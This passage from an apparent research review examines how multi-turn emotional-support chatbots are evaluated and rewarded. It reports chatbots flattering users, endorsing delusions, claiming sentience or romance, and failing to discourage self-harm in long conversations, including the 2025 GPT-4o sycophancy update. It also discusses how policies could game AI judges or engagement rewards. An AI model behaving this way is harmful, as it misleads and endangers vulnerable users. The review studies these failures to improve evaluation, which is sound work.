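| Constraint synthesis (using the latest value of every detail) | 53.8 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 90.0 |
| Object localisation (picking the items that fit a complex description) | 87.7 | 92.0 | 90.7 | 95.2 |
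| Action suppression (holding back until agreed conditions are met) | 59.9 | 64.8 | 60.9 | 64.8 |
| Reference resolution (working out what "it" means many turns later) | 76.6 | 49.9 | 69.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 71.7 | 71.6 | 77.2 | 81.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 are a real example of the pattern in conversations A and B. Their overall scores differ by 0.1, but Gemini scores 27 points higher on reference resolution and 30 points lower on constraint synthesis. For example, after a user had revised a price several times, Gemini reported an outdated one.

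The failures also seem to have different causes. In a smaller experiment, Ye and colleagues deleted the models' earlier replies from the history, leaving only the user's messages. The average score for constraint synthesis rose from 61.3 to 75.1, apparently because the models no longer picked up outdated details from their own summaries. Constraint memory fell from 44.3 to 41.2, and action suppression hardly changed. The experiment used one run and one judge, so the small changes may be noise, but the 14-point gain probably isn't.

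Sending each kind of task to the model that handles it best would give an average score of 81.1, compared with 77.2 for GPT-5.5, the best single model. Ye and colleagues present this as a sign that the models have complementary strengths, but it is weaker evidence. The gap is only 3.9 points, and it is probably slightly overestimated, since the highest of 22 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. GPT-5.5 is within about 5 points of the leader in every dimension except reference resolution, where it trails by 9, so a developer who picked a model by its overall score would have lost little.

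### What a correlation of 0.47 means

Ye and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between each pair of dimensions across the 22 configurations. A correlation of 1 means that both dimensions rank the configurations in the same order, and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. All the correlations were positive, from 0.47 to 0.90. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen configurations come in the same order in both dimensions about 66% of the time at a correlation of 0.47 and 86% of the time at 0.90, compared with 50% for unrelated dimensions.

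The dimensions therefore overlap considerably, which Ye and colleagues attribute to a general capability, but no two are identical. The overall score predicts each dimension better than most of the other dimensions do. Correlations between the overall ranking and the six separate rankings, calculated from the published scores, range from 0.73 to 0.92. The correlation is partly automatic, because each dimension makes up a sixth of the overall score.

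Two features of the study distort these correlations in opposite directions. Each dimension has only about 35 tasks, so chance errors in the scores make the dimensions look less related than they are. The overall scores also range widely, from 38.9 to 77.2, and the weakest models do badly on most dimensions, which makes the dimensions look more related than they would among similar models. The lowest correlation, between constraint synthesis and reference resolution, is 0.47. It drops to 0.07 among the seven highest-ranked configurations, whose overall scores lie within 7 points of each other. Seven configurations are too few for a precise figure, and Gemini alone accounts for about half of the disagreement. Still, overall scores should be least informative about individual dimensions when models have similar totals, which is when a developer most needs to know how the models differ.

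### The same pattern in conversations about distress

*Hy-MultiTurn* tests how well models keep track of information, and none of its dimensions measures empathy. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is closer to emotional support. It uses chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. Newer models wrote the next reply at each point in these histories, and an AI judge marked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

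Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, was the least sycophantic model, with sycophantic behaviour in 9.9% of the replies scored for sycophancy. It also rarely showed delusional behaviour. But it discouraged self-harm or violence only 5.0% of the time when the test called for it, the worst result of any model, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. A developer who counted only harmful statements would have rated Qwen3.5-9B among the best.

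Averaging can also hide differences within a category. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5.4 both had a sycophancy rate of about 21%. GPT-4 Turbo told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 23.6% of the relevant replies, and GPT-5.4 did so in 6.7%. GPT-5.4 used reflective summaries in 30.0% of replies, compared with 13.1% for GPT-4 Turbo. The average gives these two behaviours equal weight, even though telling a deluded person that their discovery will change history is dangerous and restating what someone said is one of the eight support strategies in ESConv.

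*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports a similar spread within a single model. An earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as intended in 77% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 50% of those about emotional reliance on AI, and 27% of those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions. The average, about 51%, is close only to the score for emotional reliance. The three sets may not be equally hard, so part of the spread could come from the tests. An updated model scored between 91% and 97% on all three, so an average would have summarized its results fairly.

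### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Benchmarks can show that averages hide differences, but not that those averages would mislead a developer in practice. OpenAI was misled in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

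OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains ChatGPT on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI assessed it individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

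This can happen even if the primary signal's scores stay the same. Suppose an honest reply gets 8 from the primary signal and 5 from users' ratings, and a flattering reply gets 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 7.4 to 5.8. If the weights are equal, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.0 to 6.5, and training favours flattery.

OpenAI's checks before the release did not stop the update. Its offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were not specifically looking for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release test for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". The user trial relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same kind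 of feedback the update had added to training. If people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, the trial had the same weakness as the reward and was unlikely to reveal the problem.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committing to block releases over behaviour or personality problems, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight and planned an optional early test phase for some releases. A few days earlier, in the shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

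The update as a whole almost certainly caused the behaviour, which appeared with the update and went away when OpenAI restored the earlier version. The role of the thumbs signal is less certain, because OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and does not report a version trained with all the other changes but without that signal. The case proves that a model can do well on aggregate measures while behaving badly in a way that matters. It can't show how common this is, or how often testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, because companies rarely write post-mortems about releases that go well.

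The episode is stronger evidence for scoring qualities separately than for turn-level rewards. Users give a thumbs-up to a single reply, so the signal OpenAI added was already more fine-grained in time than a session-level score. But users gave that feedback too early for it to reflect how a flattering reply affects someone over weeks of use.

### Failures that build up over a conversation

The opposite problem arises when each reply looks acceptable but the conversation as a whole goes wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges than in long ones. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned their intent, but many messages later it might give an answer that violated its safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95%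 reliable in a set of difficult long conversations.

*DelusionEval* suggests that the problem persisted in 2026. In part of the study, Moore and colleagues kept the recent messages the same and added older ones from the same conversation. With 350 extra messages, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Some of the increase may have arisen because only longer conversations could supply that many messages. The result is compatible with OpenAI's figure because OpenAI's long conversations contained requests for instructions, and GPT-5.4 never facilitated self-harm in the main part of *DelusionEval*. A model can be much more reliable at withholding instructions than at discouraging self-harm.

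Conversation length also affected behaviours differently. Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and claims to a personal relationship by about 6, and lowered the rate of discouraging harm by about 4. These estimates adjust for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour. Sycophancy showed no clear change, so a developer who tracked only sycophancy would have concluded that the model was stable.

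These tests replay old conversations, so the new replies never influence what the user writes next. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the original exchanges, using 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They found signs of escalation in both directions. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was much more likely to do the same within the next three messages, and more likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one that didn't.

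An affectionate reply could therefore look like ordinary warmth and still help draw someone in, but the logs can't establish that it does. People who are already attached to a chatbot probably write more romantic messages and talk for longer. All the participants had come to harm, so there is no comparison with people who had similar conversations and were fine.

Simulated users give researchers more control over the conversation. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had three older models talk with 50 simulated patients for up to 20 turns. An AI judge stopped each conversation at the first clear breach of a boundary, most often a promise that everything would definitely be fine. The first breach came at turn 9.21 on average when the patient followed a fixed script of rising pressure, and at turn 4.64 when the patient looked for weak points and pushed on them.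 A test limited to the first two or three replies would have missed many of these failures. However, the script gets more demanding with each stage, so the results don't separate the effect of a long conversation from the effect of harder messages.

Every breach in that study was also visible in a single reply, so a judge who scored each turn would have caught it. Other failures depend on earlier turns. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that a request that looks ordinary by itself may mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use this context and reports that safe responses in long test conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It gives no starting rates, so the size of these gains is hard to judge.

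Context can also change how a model treats an open expression of distress. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compares matched conversations that differ in whether the user has a delusional belief. In its main example, a model recognises the risk and intervenes when the user is distressed but not deluded. When the user frames the same distress in delusional terms, the model validates self-harm as meaningful. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that delusion-related language escalated much less when the model's replies took account of a running score of that language. This is some evidence that feedback during a conversation can help, although the study used the score to adjust replies, not as a training reward.

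Averages of turn-level scores can also hide failed conversations. *All Required, In Order* (2026), on clinical conversations, argues that success at each turn rarely means that the whole encounter met its requirements. One reason is that the chance of at least one failure grows with each turn. If every reply has an independent 95% chance of being acceptable, only 36% of twenty-turn conversations contain no unacceptable reply, but a developer who saw the 95% average might think the model was nearly ready for use.

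None of these studies scored every reply in isolation and then scored the whole conversation, so they don't measure how often a conversation fails without any bad replies. They do show that turn-level feedback depends heavily on how much of the conversation the judge reads.

### Ranking models and training one

Overall scores may still be good enough for many purposes. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, gave ten chat models the same requests twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation of up to eight turns. An AI judge compared the answers with those of a fixed reference model. The two settings ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98 calculated from the published scores, so the standalone requests would have been enough to show which models were better in conversation.

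The ranking was so stable because strong models were strong in both settings. Graf and colleagues also compared each model's answer at the end of a conversation with its own stand-alone answer. The judge preferred the end-of-conversation answer only 40.2% of the time for GPT-5 Chat, which had the highest win rate in both settings, and 53.2% of the time for Qwen 3 8B, which ranked seventh overall in both. GPT-5 Chat still gave better answers than Qwen 3 8B, but being in a conversation hurt its answers more.

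This matters when a developer tries to improve a model. Graf and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 additional synthetic conversations. Its win rate rose from 10.0% to 24.1% at the end of conversations, but only from 23.9% to 25.1% on single requests. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 66.7 to 61.4. A developer who looked only at single requests would have seen a gain of 1.2 points and missed both the much larger gain at the end of conversations and the loss in general knowledge.

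Another reason a score that ranks models well may be a poor training signal is that two qualities can be correlated across models but not across attempts by the same model. Suppose a model's score for each quality is the sum of its general ability, which has a variance of 100 across models, and an independent random fluctuation with a variance of 25. Across models, the correlation between the two scores is 100/125, or 0.8. But GRPO compares several attempts by the same model, so general ability is constant, only the independent fluctuations remain, and the correlation is zero.

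In real attempts, the qualities are unlikely to be so independent. A policy that misreads what the user is upset about will probably do badly on both empathy and strategy. *Hy-MultiTurn*, *DelusionEval* and *TURNWISE* all compare models with each other, so they don't show how closely the qualities move together across attempts by one model. A developer who already collects separate scores during training could calculate this directly, and it would be a better guide to what a single training score loses than any correlation between models.

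## Collecting finer feedback from people, AI judges and user behaviour

Scores for separate turns or qualities are only useful for training if they depend more on the reply than on who scores it. Researchers usually test this by giving the same replies to several raters. The share of verdicts on which the raters agree can mislead, because people who answered at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

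κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Suppose two raters each label 100 replies as safe or unsafe. If each calls 50 of them safe, they would agree on about 50 by chance. If they actually agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Now suppose each rater calls 90 replies safe. By chance, both would label about 81 replies safe and 1 unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.82. If they actually agree on 82, κ is 0, although they agree more often than the first pair. When nearly all replies are safe, a κ near zero doesn't necessarily mean the raters often disagree.

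### From overall satisfaction to specific behaviours

In *PARADISE* (1997), Walker, Litman and colleagues proposed a way to explain users' overall satisfaction with spoken systems, such as a train timetable service. Users carry out set tasks and then fill in a survey. Researchers measure task success (using κ to compare details such as the departure city with the ones in the task) and costs such as the number of utterances spent on corrections. A linear regression then finds the weights that best predict satisfaction. With made-up data for 16 users, the result was

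performance = 0.40 × task success − 0.78 × corrections

where both quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. One of the two imaginary systems completed more tasks, but the other needed far fewer corrections and came out ahead. The procedure gives no figure for rater agreement, since each user rates only their own conversation.

Walker and colleagues also applied the weights to parts of a conversation, such as the exchanges spent correcting the departure city. This turns a survey about the whole conversation into scores for its parts, but it relies on the assumption that whatever predicts overall satisfaction also predicts satisfaction with each part. They noted that this assumption needed testing. The *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019) reports that formulas fitted to one system varied widely in how well they worked on others.

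Schmitt, Schatz and Minker (2011), in *Modeling and Predicting Quality in Spoken Human-Computer Interaction*, describe two attempts to infer a rating for each exchange from one overall rating, both of which did little better than chance. They had people rate every exchange instead, and called this rating Interaction Quality. Three advanced students of computer science and engineering annotated 200 calls (4,885 exchanges) to a bus information line in Pittsburgh, on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Every call started at 5. The score normally changed by at most one point per exchange, though sudden anger could lower it by two. If a call had gone badly for a long time, the score was supposed to recover slowly.

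The raters' κ was 0.31, but their rank correlation was 0.72. They roughly agreed on which exchanges were better or worse but often differed on the exact score. In 21% of exchanges all three raters gave different scores, so Schmitt and colleagues used the median as the final label. Earlier studies of turn-by-turn ratings had found rank correlations between 0.04 and 0.32. The guidelines probably helped, but they also raise the correlation artificially, because every call starts at 5 and later exchanges tend to score lower.

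The guidelines also define Interaction Quality as a running score of the conversation so far. Training a policy to maximise the sum of these scores would penalise one bad reply again at every later turn, much as summing Q counted the same expected outcomes twice. The change in score from one turn to the next would be a better reward.

Later results with this kind of rating vary widely. *Actionable Conversational Quality Indicators for Improving Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) reports a κ of 0.68 for experienced customer service agents who used simplified rules and also labelled what needed fixing. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (2019) compares two turn-level schemes on requests to Amazon's Alexa. When three annotators rated each response by itself, their ratings had a correlation of 0.94 with each other and 0.76 with the users'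 own ratings. With the other scheme, Interaction Quality, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.36. Most of the requests came from domains where one response is enough, so raters could usually tell at once whether Alexa had succeeded, which is easier than judging whether a response consoled someone.

Raters can also disagree when they score whole conversations. In *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020), an expert and the users of a social chatbot rated the overall quality of the same conversations, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.13). The expert gave low ratings to 56% of the conversations, and the users to 40%.

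In *On Quality Ratings for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Ultes, Schmitt and Minker (2013) made a similar comparison for individual exchanges, using 128 laboratory calls by 38 people. User and expert ratings had a κ of 0.5, with near misses counted as partial agreement, and a rank correlation of 0.66. Ultes and colleagues recommend using experts because real callers would have to press a button or speak a rating after every exchange, which makes the call longer. Relying on experts is reasonable for calls about bus timetables, but in emotional support an outside rater has to guess whether the person felt understood.

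### Sixteen questions about each reply

Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, replaced ratings with 16 yes-or-no labels for specific behaviours, such as ignoring the user, contradicting an earlier statement or reacting inappropriately to someone's emotions. Students held 400 conversations of about 30 messages each with four chatbots, and paid raters then labelled every chatbot reply. For each task, raters first labelled three practice conversations and saw explanations of their mistakes. To qualify, they could make mistakes on at most one or two turns of the third conversation, depending on the task.

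A second rater labelled 100 of the conversations. Raters agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most ratings from 1 to 5, whether of single turns or whole conversations. Many of the labels were also better at telling the chatbots apart. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the label for lack of empathy showed significant differences in five of the six pairs of chatbots. Turn-by-turn ratings of emotional understanding and overall quality ratings of whole conversations each did so in only one pair. The label for ignoring the user did so in only two.

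Finch and colleagues still consider rating whole conversations a cheap and robust way to measure overall quality. Specific labels may also miss part of what an overall judgement covers. In *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs*, experts rated whole dialogues and labelled attributes such as whether the user reached their goal, but the attributes did not fully account for the ratings.

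### DistressBench

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) uses specific yes-or-no criteria for conversations about suicide and self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side of 718 conversations. A language model drafted a checklist for nearly every conversation, and the clinician then revised it, rewording 88.5% of the drafted criteria and often adding new ones. The final 6,901 criteria span seven dimensions and have weights from 1 to 20.

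Nearly all of the 419 multi-turn conversations have three user messages. The model under test writes every reply, but only the last one counts towards its score. Three AI judges decide by majority vote whether that reply meets each criterion. The best of 25 models met 88.4% of the weighted criteria, and the median model met 71.4%.

To check the AI judges, three clinicians independently assessed four models' replies to 75 of the tasks. They could see the whole conversation and marked whether the last reply met each criterion. Over 2,908 judgements, their agreement was κ = 0.64, and they were unanimous on 75% of criteria.

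| Dimension | What the criteria cover | Clinicians' raw agreement | Clinicians' κ | Criteria met by the median model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Recognising distress and its type | 75.1% | 0.33 | 82.5% |
| Compassionate engagement | Empathy without sycophancy or excessively human behaviour | 79.7% | 0.46 | 85.2% |
| De-escalation | Practical steps to reduce distress | 80.9% | 0.61 | 46.0% |
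| Actionable resources | Correct local crisis services | 89.5% | 0.77 | 70.3% |
| Disclaimers | Making clear that the model is not a clinician | 92.8% | 0.27 | 8.3% |
| Moralisation | Avoiding shaming and condescension | 85.9% | 0.21 | 98.2% |
| Harmless response | No dangerous or illegal suggestions | 84.4% | 0.39 | 94.5% |

The disclaimer criteria are a real case of the problem with κ in the example above. The clinicians gave the same verdict 92.8% of the time, but replies met only about 5% of these criteria, so chance agreement was very high. Rein and colleagues also calculated Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to such lopsided data. By that measure, agreement was highest for disclaimers (0.92) and lowest for identification (0.60).

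Unclear instructions seem to have caused the clinicians' disagreements over whether a reply identified a crisis. The guidelines didn't specify whether the reply had to name the crisis or whether acting on it was enough. Clinicians agreed no better when the user stated their distress openly or when the criterion quoted the user's words. A clearer rule might have settled many of these disagreements.

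### Do the failed turn labels discredit turn-level feedback?

To track how replies changed from turn to turn, Rein and colleagues also had the same clinicians rate individual replies as safe, ambiguous or unsafe, and decide whether they would send each one. The clinicians' agreement was barely above chance (κ was about 0.03 for safety and 0.05 for sending), so the researchers withdrew the analysis. Models scored lower on multi-turn tasks (68.5%) than on single-turn tasks (74.2%), but without usable ratings of individual replies, the benchmark can't show whether replies got worse as conversations went on.

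The fall in κ from 0.64 for final replies to 0.03 for turn labels isn't strong evidence against turn-level feedback, because the clinicians' question also changed. They checked the final reply against specific criteria, such as whether it included the number of a crisis line, but for the turn labels they had to decide what "safe" meant without a checklist.

It is also unclear whether the labels covered earlier turns. Rein and colleagues describe the 492 rated items as assistant turns in one place and as final replies in another. Both descriptions fit the sample's 41 multi-turn tasks. Three replies from each of four models per task would give 492 replies, and four final replies per task, each rated by three clinicians, would give 492 ratings. If the labels covered only final replies, the clinicians disagreed about replies they had largely agreed on when using the checklist, and the result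 is not evidence about labelling individual turns.

Rein and colleagues don't give the raw agreement for these labels, so a shortage of unsafe replies could also explain part of the low κ. The verdicts did contain some information, since replies that a clinician was willing to send met 66.5% of the criteria by that clinician's own marking, compared with 58.2% for other replies. Because the same person gave both judgements, this mostly suggests that each clinician had a personal standard.

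The result is therefore good evidence against asking for an overall verdict on a crisis reply without a shared standard, but weak evidence against turn labels in general. Finch and colleagues collected labels for every reply and got better agreement by asking about specific behaviours and training the raters. To extend the *DistressBench* checklists to earlier turns, someone would have to decide when each criterion applies. For example, a first reply that asks what happened may not need to include a crisis number yet. Having clinicians judge every reply against criteria written for that turn would test turn labels much more directly.

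Moderate disagreement between raters is tolerable in training. κ roughly approximates reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between replies. In the earlier six-turn example, error-free scores required 32 conversations of each kind at the turn level and 192 at the session level. Turn scores with a reliability of 0.64 would require 32/0.64, or 50. With a reliability of 0.05 they would require 640, and the session-level score would be the better choice. Real session-level scores also contain errors, which shifts the comparison in favour of turn scores. But extra conversations only average out random disagreement, and would not remove a bias that all the raters share.

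Rein and colleagues also tested a rule that credits a criterion if any reply in the conversation meets it. This changed 202 of the AI judges' 1,500 verdicts, 193 of them from "not met" to "met". Agreement with the clinicians fell from a κ of 0.81 to 0.61, and raw agreement fell from 91.2% to 83.2%. The clinicians had instructions to grade only the last reply, so this drop doesn't show that the new rule is worse.

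Whether a reward counts only the last reply or any reply would matter a good deal in training. Rein and colleagues examined 200 conversations in which a model recognised the crisis but missed at least one criterion for resources. In 25 of the 120 multi-turn conversations, an earlier reply had directed the user to human help but the last reply didn't. A policy rewarded only for its last reply could learn to repeat the crisis number in every reply, since any of them might be the last, while one rewarded for any reply could learn to give the number at the start and never return to the subject.

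### Scores from AI judges

A training run needs many more scores than clinicians can provide, so developers usually automate the scoring. Shi, Hao and Kong (2025), in *Beyond Coarse Labels*, built EmoCare, an emotional support dataset with about 2,600 dialogues and 42,800 messages. It divides users' problems into 45 categories, up from 13. Their framework for generating replies also includes a feedback module that evaluates each reply on four points:

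- emotional understanding
- effectiveness of the support strategy
- consistency with the context
- relevance to the topic

Shi and colleagues report that combining this feedback with the finer problem categories gave better results for several models in both automatic and human evaluations. Of the four points, relevance is easier to score than effectiveness, because a judge can check relevance by reading the conversation so far, while whether a strategy was effective depends partly on what the user does next. None of the four is specifically about safety, which makes up much of *DistressBench*.

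In *DistressBench*, the panel of AI judges agreed with individual clinicians more closely (a κ of 0.73) than the clinicians agreed with each other (0.64). A majority of three votes averages out some of the noise in each vote, so the higher agreement doesn't mean the panel is more expert. Rein and colleagues also picked the best of 455 possible panels, but this made little difference, since agreement on held-out tasks was still about 0.73.

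A second panel, with no judges in common with the first, ranked the 25 models almost identically but scored them 0.045 lower on average. A uniform difference in strictness like this wouldn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group average, but a preference for length would. When the same model attempted the same task three times, its longer replies tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.26. GRPO makes the same kind of comparison, so it would probably push a policy towards longer replies. Some of that could be an improvement, because crisis numbers and safety plans take up space. Rein and colleagues do not license *DistressBench* for training, but checklists written for training could also favour longer replies.

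Like clinicians, AI judges may do better with specific questions than with overall verdicts. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to judge a social chatbot's replies. It often disagreed with experts about which of two replies was better, but it matched them more than 90% of the time on whether a reply had a specific fault, such as being off-topic or unfriendly. However, high agreement is easy to reach when a fault is rare. GPT-3.5 labelled only 9% of the original chatbot's replies unfriendly, and if experts found the same share, a judge that never used the label would match them 91% of the time.

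### Signals users give without being asked

Users also give indirect feedback on a chatbot's replies through what they do next. They may continue the conversation, leave, write at length, sound pleased or ask for a different answer. Developers can collect these signals without hiring raters, and each signal is tied to a particular turn. In video conversations, a listener's facial expression can also serve as feedback.

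Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested such signals on the Chai app, where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. They tried three ways of labelling a reply as engaging: the user kept writing, the user didn't ask for a new version, or the user gave it a high star rating, which the app requests for only 5% of replies. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to pick the best of several candidate replies, leaving the chatbot unchanged.

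In live tests by Irvine and colleagues, conversations were up to 70% longer with a reward model, and the share of new users who came back rose by more than 30%. More data helped considerably, and with 24 million labelled replies even a small reward model made conversations about 50% longer. Because the researchers randomly assigned users to versions with and without the reward model, the model almost certainly caused the change. The tests don't show that people were better off, since the researchers treated engagement as the goal.

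Pang and colleagues checked for side effects. They took 3.1 million replies that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had sent to the public, and labelled each one good or bad using several signals from the user's next message. A classifier trained on one of these signals then picked the best of 20 candidate replies. Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with ordinary BlenderBot replies, and GPT-3.5 labelled unwanted behaviours. The table shows results for three of the signals, where the lead is the share of comparisons the chosen replies won minus the share they lost, in percentage points.

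| What counted as a good reply | Lead over ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user answered at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user wrote at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user sounded joyful and wrote at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for long answers from users produced the replies people liked best, but also somewhat more unfriendly ones. Pang and colleagues suspect that some replies provoked users into responding. Selecting for joy did nearly as well in the comparisons and halved the rate of controversial replies, though they caution that this could also mean less discussion of serious matters.

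For emotional support, this would be a major flaw. When the user in conversation B brings up the manager, the message is likely to be sad, so a label based on joy would mark the question that prompted it as a bad reply. Signals that cover more of the conversation might avoid this mistake. Pang and colleagues tried using the number of later user messages and the words in them, but couldn't train an effective classifier on either.

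The label based on whether the user answered counts the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even when the user stopped writing because they had got the help they needed. Rewarding a model for keeping people talking could also encourage romantic messages, which tended to precede longer conversations in the chat logs of people harmed by chatbots. OpenAI's addition of thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training in 2025 suggests that rewarding explicit approval is not much safer.

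### Cost, bias and blind spots

Finch and colleagues' raters took a median of 15.2 minutes per conversation to apply the final set of behaviour labels, 19.9 minutes to give eight turn-by-turn ratings, and 2.8 minutes to give the same ratings for the conversation as a whole. At the study's rate of $20 an hour, labelling 1,000 conversations once would cost about $5,100 for the behaviour labels and $930 for the overall ratings, not including training raters or checking their agreement. Behaviour labelling yields about 15 labelled replies per conversation instead of one overall judgement.

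| Source | Cost | Likely bias | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' own ratings | Low, but asking at every turn disrupts the conversation | Only some users respond, and people may favour agreement | Harm that appears later; a survey at the end also doesn't locate the bad turn |
| Outside human raters | Minutes of skilled work per conversation | Personal standards where the instructions are vague | What the person felt but didn't write |
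| AI judges | Low per reply, once people have written and checked the criteria | Longer replies can score higher | Qualities that the criteria leave out |
| User behaviour | Almost nothing for an app that already has users | Favours replies that prolong or brighten the conversation | Whether a person left because they were satisfied or because they gave up |

Reinforcement learning limits the choice further, because every round of training needs scores for new conversations. The clinicians in *DistressBench* assessed 300 replies, enough for about twelve GRPO groups of four six-turn conversations each. Human labels are therefore more practical for training a reward model or checking an AI judge than for scoring each round directly. Signals from real users also arrive too slowly for most experiments. A simulated user can react within seconds, by answering at length, cheering up or leaving,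 but its reactions are informative only if real people would react the same way.

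## Experiments that split one conversation score over its turns

A rating at the end of a conversation is some of the easiest human feedback to collect, because the person gives one number without interrupting the conversation. But training a reward model to score single replies requires a target score for each reply. Several research groups have tried to produce those targets by dividing the conversation's score among its turns, using either a statistical fit or a language model. If this works, developers get turn-level rewards without asking anyone to rate a turn.

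### Sum decomposition

The standard statistical method, sum decomposition, works like the earlier calculation that recovered the values of a question and a piece of advice from the totals of two conversations. A neural network takes the place of the two unknowns. This reward model, r_θ, reads the history h_t and the reply y_t and outputs a number. Training adjusts its parameters θ so that the numbers for a whole conversation add up to the conversation's score R. The quantity to minimise, averaged over the recorded conversations, is

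loss = (R − [r_θ(h_1, y_1) + … + r_θ(h_T, y_T)])²

Suppose a six-turn conversation has a score of 24 and the model's outputs for the six turns add up to 18. The loss is 36, and the update pushes all six outputs up equally. Differences between turns emerge only over many conversations. The model's output for opening questions rises if they keep appearing in conversations that it underrates, and its output for lists of tips falls if they keep appearing in conversations that it overrates.

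*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) reviews several variants of the method. RUDDER predicts the final score and divides the prediction into contributions from each step, while IRCR spreads the score evenly. A plain least-squares fit takes a lot of computation for long conversations because the reward model has to process every turn to learn from one rating. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) reduces this computation by sampling K of the T turns at random, adding up their predicted rewards and multiplying the sum by T/K. This gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the full sum, and the noise mattered when other researchers applied the method to dialogue.

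### Ratings and facial expressions from video calls

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested sum decomposition on CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations of about half an hour each. After each call, the participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall. The method, GELI, combines this rating (the "global explicit" feedback) with the listener's facial expressions during the call (the "local implicit" feedback). The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because the model it trained was Llama 2, but few later experiments have used people's ratings of their own conversations.

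The reward model minimises a weighted sum of two errors. One is the randomised form of the sum-decomposition loss above. The other is the squared difference between the predicted reward for a reply and a label that is 1 if the listener looked happy in response and 0 otherwise. A separate image classifier supplies these labels. The reward model reads only text, so it can later score a text chatbot's replies. Lee and colleagues trained it on 500 conversations, then used it to train Llama 2 with PPO on dialogue histories from another 600.

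Three hundred crowdworkers compared replies to dialogue histories from CANDOR. For each criterion, they could tick every reply they thought met it. The table shows the percentage of replies they ticked.

| Criterion | Llama 2 | Rating split alone | Facial expressions alone | Both (GELI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional connection | 30.7 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 39.7 |
| Likely to make the user feel positive | 26.7 | 16.3 | 25.3 | 44.3 |
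| Would talk to this chatbot again | 28.0 | 11.3 | 26.0 | 41.7 |
| Specific to what the user said | 77.3 | 68.7 | 67.7 | 80.3 |
| Made sense | 80.3 | 69.0 | 90.0 | 80.7 |

Splitting the rating without guidance made the model worse than the original Llama 2 on all eight criteria. Training on facial expressions alone also lowered most scores. GELI, which combines the two, clearly improved six criteria and left the other two (specificity and making sense) about the same. The gains were smaller on a second set of dialogues, written by GPT-3.5. Workers said they would talk to the GELI model again in 70% of cases, compared with 66% for Llama 2 and 30% for the model trained on the unguided split.

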